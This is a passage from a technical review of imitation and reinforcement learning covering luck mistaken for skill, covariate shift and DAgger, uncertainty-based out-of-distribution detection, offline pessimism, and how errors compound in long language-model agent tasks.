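Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that, under this method, a policy can reliably achieve a target exactly when, given the actions so far, knowing that a run reached the target provides no information about how the environment responded. This always holds in a deterministic environment, where repeating the same actions gives the same result. Most of the standard tests were deterministic or nearly so, which hid the problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved in 2022 that such methods need nearly deterministic dynamics, along with other conditions, to find the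 best policy.

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average. It sorts runs into groups that reflect the agent's behaviour but contain no information about luck, then labels every run with its group's average return. In the example, the runs in which the agent gambled all get the label 3 and the others get 6, so asking for the highest label gives the certain reward.

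They compared this with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that learns values, on three tasks with random outcomes. The best possible score on each is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

A different remedy keeps individual runs but changes what counts as a success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies policies that imitate only the successful runs in a record. Russo proves that imitating those runs exactly can't make the policy worse if success is the true objective. For tasks with a range of returns, the engineer can label each run a success with a probability proportional to its return. In the example, a run that earned 6 points is a success with probability 0.6 and one that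 earned 10 always is, so the certain reward succeeds 60% of the time and the gamble 30%.

The choice of criterion matters a lot. The table starts with a policy that picks each option half the time and earns 4.5 points on average. Each round produces a new policy, which generates the runs for the next round.

| What counts as a success | Chance of the certain reward after one round | Average after one round | Average after many rounds |
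|---|---|---|---|
| A return of at least 6 | 77% | 5.3 | 6 |
| Random label, in proportion to the return | 67% | 5.0 | 6 |
| A return of 10 | 0% | 3.0 | 3 |

A threshold can speed up learning if it separates good actions from bad ones, as the threshold of 6 does here. Russo found the same pattern in a choice between 100 actions, where one reliably returned about 0.9 and the others averaged 0.5 but varied widely. Moderately high thresholds worked better than labels proportional to the return, but very high ones selected the volatile actions and made the policy worse.

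Weighting labels in proportion to the return is safe, but learning can be slow. Suppose one action succeeds 50.5% of the time and another 49.5%. If the policy starts by choosing between them at random, one round of imitation raises its probability of picking the better action from 50% to only 50.5%. It needs about 230 rounds to pick that action 99% of the time.

Russo left open whether repeated rounds always lead to the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that they do for a broad class of tasks. Their update multiplies each action's probability by its expected return, then rescales the products to add up to one. In the example, each round doubles the odds of the certain reward, so after ten rounds they are 1,024 to 1. For a single decision, the number of rounds needed to come within ε of the best result grows only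 with log(1/ε). For long tasks with a discount factor below 1, their bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε.

The result covers only actions that the initial policy sometimes takes, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. It also assumes exact expected returns, which a real learner must estimate from noisy runs.

Repeated rounds of training also correct a related mistake about the agent's own skill. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among random players, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win. A model that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would always follow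 a first diamond with two more and win. If the model trains repeatedly on its own winning games, this share rises to a half, then two thirds, and approaches one.

### Actions that look like evidence

A policy can also draw false conclusions from its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box she opened and what she found, but not that she knew where the prize was.

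The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box with probability one half, and that she will then find the prize. When the model makes the choice itself, it opens a box at random, so its probability of finding the prize is one half. But it still predicts the prize with certainty, because the chosen box contained the prize in every record.

With θ for the position of the prize and a for the chosen box, the model uses P(θ | a), which equals 1 when θ = a. This is correct for the expert's choices, because her knowledge of θ caused them. The model's own choice has no such cause, so it should leave the probability of θ unchanged. Ortega and colleagues write this as

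P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

where "do" marks an action as an intervention from outside the recorded process. What the model observes after the action is still evidence, and it should learn from that in the usual way.

The mistake occurs only when an input that influenced the expert is missing from the learner's observations. Neither the boxes nor the expert behaves randomly once θ is known, so the cause is missing information, not environmental noise. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes the same problem as a mismatch between the distribution of the expert's demonstrations and the distribution the learner creates by acting.

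Over a long task, false evidence can overwhelm real evidence. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this with five levers, only one of which is correct in each episode. The expert knows which one, but sometimes pulls another by mistake. The learner doesn't know, and the feedback it receives after each pull is sometimes wrong.

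Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. If the learner pulls a lever at random and treats the pull as the expert's, its odds that this lever is correct, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 0.9/0.025 = 36. Negative feedback then divides the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which leaves them at nine times their value before the pull. With this expert, repeated failures would outweigh repeated pulls only if the feedback were wrong less than 3% of the time.

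In some settings, the learner kept pulling its first lever for 2,000 steps and was right in only one episode in five, no better than chance. A small change in the error rate of the expert or the feedback could switch the learner from success to failure. When the expert made more mistakes, the learner succeeded across a wider range of feedback error rates, because each expert action was weaker evidence about the correct lever and the learner therefore inferred less from its own actions. A second learner, which learned only from the feedback and not from its own pulls, matched the expert whenever the feedback was informative.

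Engineers have seen similar behaviour in driving policies, which may repeat their last steering or braking command. Swamy and colleagues also trained a simulated running robot to match a speed that only the expert knew. They gave the cloned policy its last five observations and actions, which should have helped it work out the speed, but it performed worse. A policy trained with DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner reached by itself, did not get sharply worse when given the same history.

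Training on the learner's own attempts can also work without an expert. Douglas and colleagues used a padlock with 15 switches, where ten settings were always the same and five changed from game to game. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so their last moves always opened the lock. A model trained on these games predicted that its own guesses would work too. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, labelled with what actually happened, and the divergence between the predicted and true chances of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

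The extra training barely raised the model's success rate at opening the lock, from 16% to about 17%, because it could not reveal the hidden settings. But it corrected the model's prediction of success, which matters if the model has to decide whether to try again. A larger model or more expert games would not have corrected this prediction, because the original predictions were already accurate for experts. Language models that build on their own mistakes may partly be making the same error of judging their own actions as if an expert had taken them.

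### Which errors need a noisy environment

Of the five mechanisms, only the confusion of luck with skill always depends on random responses from the environment. A noise floor can come from the environment or from an expert who varies her actions. The other three can arise when both the environment and the expert are deterministic.

| Remaining error | Necessary condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
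| Small bias hidden in the loss | Noisy outcomes or actions, and a bias that keeps its sign | Compare average predictions with outcomes, then train further |
| Parameters that keep moving | Updates that disagree, from noisy data or minibatches | Lower the learning rate over time, or average the parameters |
| Values that are too high | Errors in the estimates, from any source | Reduce those errors, use a second set of estimates, or add a penalty |
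| Luck mistaken for skill | Random outcomes that affect the return | Use average returns, or labels in proportion to the return |
| Own actions taken as evidence | An input that only the expert had | Treat actions as interventions, or train on the learner's own attempts |

Lowering the learning rate or averaging the parameters removes their fluctuations under SGD, and can also reduce overestimated values. Neither helps a policy that is conditioned on a return achieved by luck, or on its own guesses as if they were an expert's actions. Better optimisation only fits such a policy more closely to the wrong target, so the engineer has to change the objective or the data.

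## How accumulated variance carries a policy outside its training data

A policy's remaining errors usually do limited harm while it stays in situations its training covered. Suppose the operator never let the robot get more than 10 centimetres from the centre line. Within that distance, the cloned policy reduces the offset by a tenth at each step. Beyond it, the training data contains no examples, and the policy happens to steer slightly the wrong way, which increases the offset by 5% per step. The robot's next offset therefore averages 8.6 centimetres if it starts at 9.5 centimetres, but 11.0 if it starts at 10.5.

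Noise can push the robot outside the states covered by its training data, where the policy makes larger errors, and these errors take the robot to even less familiar states. This feedback loop produces covariate shift, which means that the inputs a model receives in use have a different distribution from those in its training data.

### How soon noise carries the robot out

If the robot has no feedback and moves exactly 1 centimetre to the left or right at random at each step, its squared offset grows by 1 per step on average, because an offset of x leads to a squared offset of (x + 1)² or (x − 1)², which average x² + 1. The squared offset is 100 at the edge of the zone, so the robot takes 100 steps on average to first get there. If each move is half a centimetre, the squared offset grows by only 0.25 per step on average, and the average time rises to 400 steps.

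The difference is much larger in short tasks. About 5% of the walks with 1-centimetre moves reach the edge within twenty steps. With half-centimetre moves, the robot reaches it only if all twenty moves go the same way, which happens about once in 520,000 walks.

Feedback makes exits rarer but also more sensitive to the size of the noise. With a = 0.9 and normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 1 cm, the offset in the linear feedback model has a long-run standard deviation of 2.3 cm. The edge is then 4.4 standard deviations away, and the robot is outside the zone 0.0013% of the time. If σ rises by half, to 1.5 cm, the edge is 2.9 standard deviations away and the robot is outside the zone 0.37% of the time, about 280 times as often. Both percentages assume that the policy keeps steering correctly outside the zone, so they measure only the first part of the loop. Over 1,000 steps,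 the less noisy robot has at most a 1.3% chance of ever leaving the zone, while the noisier one will probably leave it at least once.

Average variance can be a poor guide to this risk. Suppose a second robot has the same feedback but slides on only one step in 400, each time 20 centimetres to one side. The variance of its slides is 20²/400 = 1 cm², so its offset has the same long-run variance as the first robot's with σ = 1. But it needs seven steps to get back inside the zone after each slide, so it is outside about 1.7% of the time, more than a thousand times as often as the first robot.

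Extra variance does little harm while the robot stays inside the zone, because the policy corrects it, but a robot that leaves may fail the rest of the task. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on how often the robot leaves and how well it recovers, and a short test may not reveal either. With σ = 1.5, an engineer would have less than a 20% chance of seeing the robot leave in a 50-step test.

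### A bound that grows with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this loop can cost a cloned policy. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost over T steps. If the policy π disagrees with the expert's policy π* on a share ε of the states that the expert visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

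In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) informally derive a bound on a policy's expected loss over T steps. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case, it never recovers and loses 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from t onward. Weighting these losses by their probabilities and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε, and never more than T.

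The table shows the result for a policy that disagrees with the expert on one step in a thousand.

| Steps (T) | Expected loss if each mistake costs one step | Expected loss if the first mistake is final | T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

Going from 20 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by 5 if the policy can recover and by about 23 if it can't.

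Ross and Bagnell's small example shows that the bound is tight. Its cloned policy has an expected cost of

(1 − εT)J(π*) + T²ε

This is the cost of a policy that can go wrong only at the first step. With probability εT, it makes a mistake there and incurs a cost of 1 at every step of the task, which adds εT × T = T²ε to its expected cost. Otherwise it does exactly as well as the expert. Its error rate on the expert's states, averaged over all T steps, is εT / T = ε, so the policy would look very accurate in a test on the expert's record.

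The example assumes an error rate without showing that a learner must make errors. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning would copy the expert perfectly in this task after a single demonstration. They also prove, more generally, that with S states and N demonstrations, every learning method loses at least a constant times ST²/N on some task, even if it can question the expert while practising. In the hard cases, there are states the learner never visits while practising, so it knows neither what the expert would do there nor what its own actions would lead to.

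This limit allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step. If all steps share one set of parameters, the sharper bound for cloning with the log loss, described earlier, grows only in proportion to T.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own states

Recovery changes the result. Suppose that one wrong action, followed by the expert's actions for the rest of the task, adds at most u to the total cost. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove that

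J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits. With u = 5, T = 1,000 and an error rate of one in a thousand, the extra cost is at most 5, compared with 368 if the first mistake is final. In the worst case u is as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to get a low error rate on the states that the policy itself reaches. It starts with ordinary behaviour cloning. The learner then runs its policy, and the expert says what she would have done in each state the policy reached. The learner adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats the process. Finally, the engineer keeps the policy that performed best in validation.

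The best single policy has an error of ε_N on all the states collected. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error rate of at most ε_N plus a constant divided by T on the states it visits. The proof requires enough runs in each round and a loss function of a suitable shape. The bound guarantees a low error rate only if ε_N is small, which is not certain, because a simple policy that can copy the expert near the centre line may be unable to copy her near the walls as well.

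Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear model learned from a human driver to steer the kart using the game's images. Each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 images. Under ordinary cloning, extra laps by the human driver did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

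In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy often got stuck right next to one, a position missing from its training data. DAgger's policy also got stuck at first, but it learned to escape after receiving labels for those positions. It travelled an average distance of 2,980 per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. The average rose slightly to 3,030 when the expert also made some of the moves in early rounds, with its share halving each round. This may be because the learner spent less time stuck and collected more varied data.

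DAgger needs an expert to give the correct action for states she did not choose, which is difficult for a person who has to name a steering angle without feeling the car respond. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (*Feedback in Imitation Learning*, 2021) therefore asked when a learner can rely on demonstrations alone. Enough demonstrations suffice in principle if the learner's policy class can represent the expert's policy. The learner has to query the expert repeatedly if its policy class can't represent that policy and it reaches some states that the expert never visits.

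Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real tasks fall between these cases. The learner can't copy the expert exactly, but the expert visits every relevant state occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. If the expert spends 0.1% of her time near the walls and the learner spends 5%, then C is at least 50. The extra cost of ordinary cloning is at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε. With the earlier numbers and C = 50, that is 250 instead of 5. A learner with a good simulator can find out which states its policy reaches and give more weight to the expert's examples there, which removes the factor C without asking the expert any new questions.

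They also found that plain cloning did very well on the standard tests of the time, so those tests were too easy to show the loop. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, likewise argue that practice in the environment becomes necessary when a learner can't copy the expert everywhere, for example because a robot's body or sensors differ from a person's. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that asking the expert can beat cloning when she can recover. In its example, the number of demonstrations cloning needs to avoid losing half of the maximum reward grows with the product of the horizon and the number of recoverable states.

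The alternative is to widen the familiar zone before training by disturbing the expert on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues do.

### When the environment changes instead

A policy can also meet unfamiliar states because the world has changed. If a new cleaner waxes the whole corridor, the robot is outside its training data at the first step. No variance has to accumulate first, and the added error per step is the same whether the task lasts one step or a thousand.

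Engineers can often tell self-caused shift from a changed environment by plotting the policy's error against the step number. With self-caused shift, the error starts low and rises during the run, at least in runs where the robot leaves the zone. With a changed environment, the error is usually high from the start. The remedies also differ. More demonstrations near the walls of the old corridor would help a robot that drifts there, but they would contain no information about wax.

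A small change in the environment can also start the loop. If the wax only raised σ from 1 to 1.5, each step would still be well within the operator's experience. A cloned policy would steer as accurately as before, but it would reach the edge of its zone far more often.

Researchers disagree about the cause of a related failure, in which a self-driving car starts to brake and then keeps braking because its previous action is one of its inputs. Some attribute it to a mistake about causes, like the one made by the policies that took their own actions as evidence. Spencer and colleagues reply that such a mistake can't persist with unlimited and varied data if the car observes everything the expert observed. They think the car has learned to rely on an input that predicts the expert's actions well but shifts badly once the car's own errors affect it.

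### Whether the policy can notice

A robot that could detect when it had left the region covered by its training data could stop or ask for help. Epistemic uncertainty should rise in unfamiliar states, so many researchers use it as an alarm. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. An alarm no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

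The best method for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the test. Charpentier and colleagues trained agents on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and then replaced their observations with random numbers. Ensembles detected the change poorly, as did dropout, which imitates an ensemble by switching off random parts of one network. Two methods that raise uncertainty far from the training data did very well. One was PostNet, which estimates how densely the training data cover each input. With photographs, however, *probly* (2026) found that ensembles were among the best methods for recognising images unlike the training set and PostNet was among the worst.

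One likely reason is that random numbers are an extreme change to a state of only a few measurements, whereas an unfamiliar photograph still resembles other photographs in many ways. Neither test is much like a robot's drift from 9.5 to 10.5 centimetres. Charpentier and colleagues also tested milder disturbances. The two distance-based methods usually became more uncertain when the states were noisier, but random changes to the agent's actions were the hardest to detect for every method.

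Disagreement within an ensemble also does not reveal mistakes that all its members share. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) derives a formula for value estimates in a changed environment. Under this formula, strong disagreement guarantees a large average error, but the error can also be large when the members agree closely.

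Ensemble members can also agree because part of the situation is hidden. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of driving, uses an ensemble to predict what the car will observe next. If a lorry hides another vehicle and the visible traffic moves in a simple way, all the members may make the same confident prediction, even though the car has no information about the hidden vehicle.

Noise can cause the opposite mistake, where a familiar state is flagged as unfamiliar. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the plain variance of an ensemble's predictions mixes noise with epistemic uncertainty. Its method instead measures how much more spread out the members' combined prediction is than their individual predictions, and counts a state as unfamiliar when this difference exceeds a calibrated threshold.

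Even a well-calibrated alarm can be wrong most of the times it goes off if the event it detects is rare. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of the steps outside the zone and goes off by mistake on 1% of the steps inside it. The robot with σ = 1.5 is outside 0.37% of the time, so only about a quarter of the alarms are correct. In a task of 1,000 steps, the robot would stop unnecessarily about ten times.

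### Imagined runs that return to familiar ground

Some agents need a warning signal for runs simulated entirely by a model. Dreamer, a widely used family of methods, compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called a latent state. Its world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The agent then practises in imagined runs, where the model makes each prediction from the previous one, with no new images to correct it.

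Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether ensemble disagreement shows when such a run has gone wrong. They trained two versions of the world model on four simulated tasks, one swinging up a pole on a cart and the others making three different robots run or hop. They trained each version five times per task, with a million steps of experience each time. A separate ensemble of five networks predicted the next latent state, and the disagreement between the networks was the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

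For each trained model, the researchers picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest, then used the model to generate ten imagined runs of 50 steps from each state. They carried out the same actions in the real simulator and compared the robot's body positions with those a decoder read from the latent states of the imagined runs. This gave 500 comparisons per step for each task, model and type of start.

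The position error grew during the imagined runs from both types of start. The disagreement stayed low throughout the runs from familiar starts. In runs from unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the familiar level, even as the imagined robot and the real one moved further apart.

Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent states towards which the model's predictions tend to move. The attractor lies where training data were plentiful, so the five networks agree there. In the corridor, such a model might predict that a robot near a wall will return to the centre line within a few steps, although the same actions would leave the real robot against the wall. The networks' agreement would correctly reflect how well they model the centre of the corridor, even though the real robot is not there.

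Some of the fall in disagreement may be regression to the mean, since the researchers chose the unfamiliar starts for their extreme values. Regression can't explain the familiar starts, where the error grew although the disagreement was low and stable. The decoder is also an unlikely cause, because when the model received a new image at every step, the decoded positions stayed accurate from familiar starts and became more accurate from unfamiliar ones. The evidence for the attractor is weaker. It consists mainly of two-dimensional plots of selected runs, and the researchers describe it as an observation, not a definitive finding.

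Across 5,000 imagined runs per task and model, the predicted rewards were also systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator. The familiar region probably contains much successful behaviour, because a trained agent spends most of its time succeeding. A run that drifts there by mistake therefore looks safe and is predicted to earn high reward.

For comparison, the researchers examined an ensemble that predicts physical measurements directly, like that of Chua and colleagues. When it started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high, correctly indicating that the predictions were unreliable. The comparison used examples from a single task, but it suggests that engineers can't assume an uncertainty warning tested on physical measurements will work on latent states. An agent that checks its uncertainty after each new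 image is less vulnerable to a missed warning than one that relies on a long imagined run.

Another approach is to train the forecast on whole runs. In *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023) first train an ensemble to predict complete trajectories. They then train a second model on how observed trajectories differ from the forecasts of randomly chosen ensemble members, so that it learns the distribution of those differences. Because the differences include errors that build up over many steps, the second model can learn how aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty interact. On a pushing task and a drone task, the resulting forecasts matched the observed trajectories better than two alternatives did, whether epistemic uncertainty was low or high. However, the method can learn only from the kinds of runs that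 were recorded, so it may miss drift that doesn't appear in them.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of actions and rewards, with no chance to practise. It looks for actions with a high predicted return, but some unfamiliar actions have one only because the prediction is wrong. An agent that could practise would try these actions and discover the error, whereas an offline agent has no way to correct it until the policy is in use.

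The common remedy is to lower the predicted reward where the agent's models disagree. As *UNIQ* (2026) summarises it, the method MOPO, from 2020, replaces the reward r for action a in state s with

r(s, a) − λ × (the standard deviation of the ensemble's predictions)

where λ sets the amount of pessimism. *UNIQ* itself applies a similar penalty to the estimated value of an action instead of to the reward.

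Suppose the record covers one route along the corridor well, and the models predict a return of 5 points for it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A second route is rare in the record, and the models predict a return of 7 points for it, with a standard deviation of 3.

| λ | Score of the familiar route | Score of the rare route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | Rare |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 5.5 | Rare |
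| 1 | 4.8 | 4.0 | Familiar |

If the rare route really returns 2 points, the agent with λ = 1 gains 3 points by avoiding it. If the prediction of 7 was right, the agent loses 2 points on every walk and never discovers this, because it never takes the rare route.

λ is also hard to choose, because the size of the disagreement depends on the task. *UNIQ* therefore rescales the disagreement with conformal calibration, which uses a model's errors on held-out data to set the width of its error margins. But the held-out data normally come from the same record as the training data, so they provide little evidence of how wrong the models are far outside it.

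A stricter method from 2020 labels every state with high disagreement a "HALT" region and gives an unlimited penalty for entering it. This prevents the agent from exploiting model errors there, but it also rules out any improvement that requires passing briefly through unfamiliar states. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model to detect unfamiliar actions and restricts the policy selectively instead of penalising everything unfamiliar.

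All these penalties target epistemic uncertainty, but the exit calculation gives a reason to penalise noise as well. If the robot has crossed two stretches of floor thousands of times, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 1.5, the models agree about both, so the epistemic penalty is zero on each. But noise pushes the robot out of its familiar zone about 280 times as often on the second stretch. Charpentier and colleagues also describe very noisy regions as potentially dangerous, because the environment behaves unpredictably there.

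Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Dreamer*, penalise predicted noise for a different reason. Their agent can still practise, and a second network invents starting states for its imagined runs. To keep that network from exploiting faults in the world model, they penalise states where the model's prediction of the next state is very spread out. They treat the spread as a sign of a bad model rather than a hazard in the world. On average, their agent learned 1.67 times as fast as a recent version of Dreamer, but this figure reflects the whole method, not just the penalty.

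A penalty on noise also steers the agent away from actions with good expected reward merely because their results vary, as when Özalp's penalty made a spacecraft land worse in strong wind. A planner would not need the penalty if it simulated the noise far enough ahead and accurately modelled what happens outside the zone. But many planners look only a few steps ahead, and a world model with an attractor could predict that the robot is safely back at the centre line just when it has left the zone.

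## Long tasks carried out by language-model agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. When the model works as an agent, it also runs programs, searches files or sends messages, and reads the results before it continues. Its later steps build on its earlier ones, as in a world model's imagined runs, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the task.

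A well-known argument concludes that such agents must fail at long tasks. If an agent makes a mistake at each step with probability ε, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes T steps with probability

(1 − ε)^T

With ε = 1%, this is 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, read the same formula more hopefully. It implies that the success rate falls to s after

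T = ln s / ln(1 − ε)

steps, which grows very quickly as ε approaches zero.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the per-step error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy by less than one percentage point but lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long. Scores on short tests can therefore improve slowly while the length of the tasks an agent can complete grows quickly.

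Both readings assume that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects them. Correction alone can change the result greatly. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but notices and undoes 90% of its errors has an effective error rate of 0.1%.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use a coin to show why independence matters. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed only if the same fair coin lands heads. Each step succeeds half the time, and so does the whole task. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two steps' success rates gives one quarter in both cases.

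The correct product uses conditional probabilities:

P(success) = (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_T)

Here λ_t is the hazard, the probability that step t fails given that all earlier steps succeeded. This holds however the steps depend on one another, provided that one failed step ends the task. The simple formula is the special case of a constant hazard.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores in up to 50 steps. In both models they tested, steps tended to succeed or fail together under two of three definitions of a successful step. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates underestimated the chance that every step so far had succeeded.

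### A constant failure rate, and the doubts about it

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives agents software tasks and compares their success with the time people need for the same tasks. A model's 50% horizon is the human working time at which its estimated success rate is one half. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human working time. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and an agent completes a task of length t with probability

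2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough, given the noise in the data. However, METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, compared with about three times under a constant rate. People also did better on long tasks than a constant rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant rate would imply about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded more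 than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another analyst had fitted the data with a Weibull curve,

2^(−(t/h)^k)

which has a constant hazard if k = 1, a falling one if k is below 1 and a rising one if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 84% of tasks a tenth as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 93% under a constant rate. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, it succeeds 6% of the time instead of 0.1%.

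The choice of curve most affects estimates at high reliability. If the 50% horizon is ten hours, the 99% horizon is about nine minutes under a constant rate and about half a minute with k = 0.6. METR's usual curve, the log-logistic, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but its 99% horizons are about twenty times as long. Ord therefore regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

The hazard may appear to fall only because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The hazard is constant within each task. But average success is 75% on ten-minute tasks, 62% on twenty-minute tasks and 55% on thirty-minute tasks, so the apparent chance of failing in each further ten minutes drops from 25% to 17% and then to 11%.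 This happens because easy tasks make up a larger share of the agent's successes as tasks get longer.

The hazard within each task could be rising even when success against task length follows a log-logistic or Weibull curve. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that measuring the curve alone, however precisely, can't rule it out.

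Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, an agent succeeds on a task with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where Z is the difficulty of the task and s sets the time scale. Two independent runs therefore both succeed with probability

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k)

The probability that two runs of a task both succeed equals the probability that a single run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), two successes on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. The equivalent length is four hours if k = 0.5, and about 1.4 hours if k = 2.

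Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data and estimated 1/k, which is above 1 if the hazard falls. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above 1, so the repeated runs give no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the first release, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, the intervals lay entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. In the second release, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals entirely below 1 in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times were measured rather than estimated.

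The test assumes that runs are independent once the task's difficulty is known, and that difficult tasks are equally common at every length. Even if both assumptions hold, a k above 1 does not necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work, because tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

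### Mistakes that follow mistakes

Sinha and colleagues varied the length of a simple task. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common English words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure had to be an error in carrying out the steps.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this result. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to a wrong total.

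To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so the length of the text alone reduced their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models too. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. The policies that took their own actions as evidence about the world made a related error.

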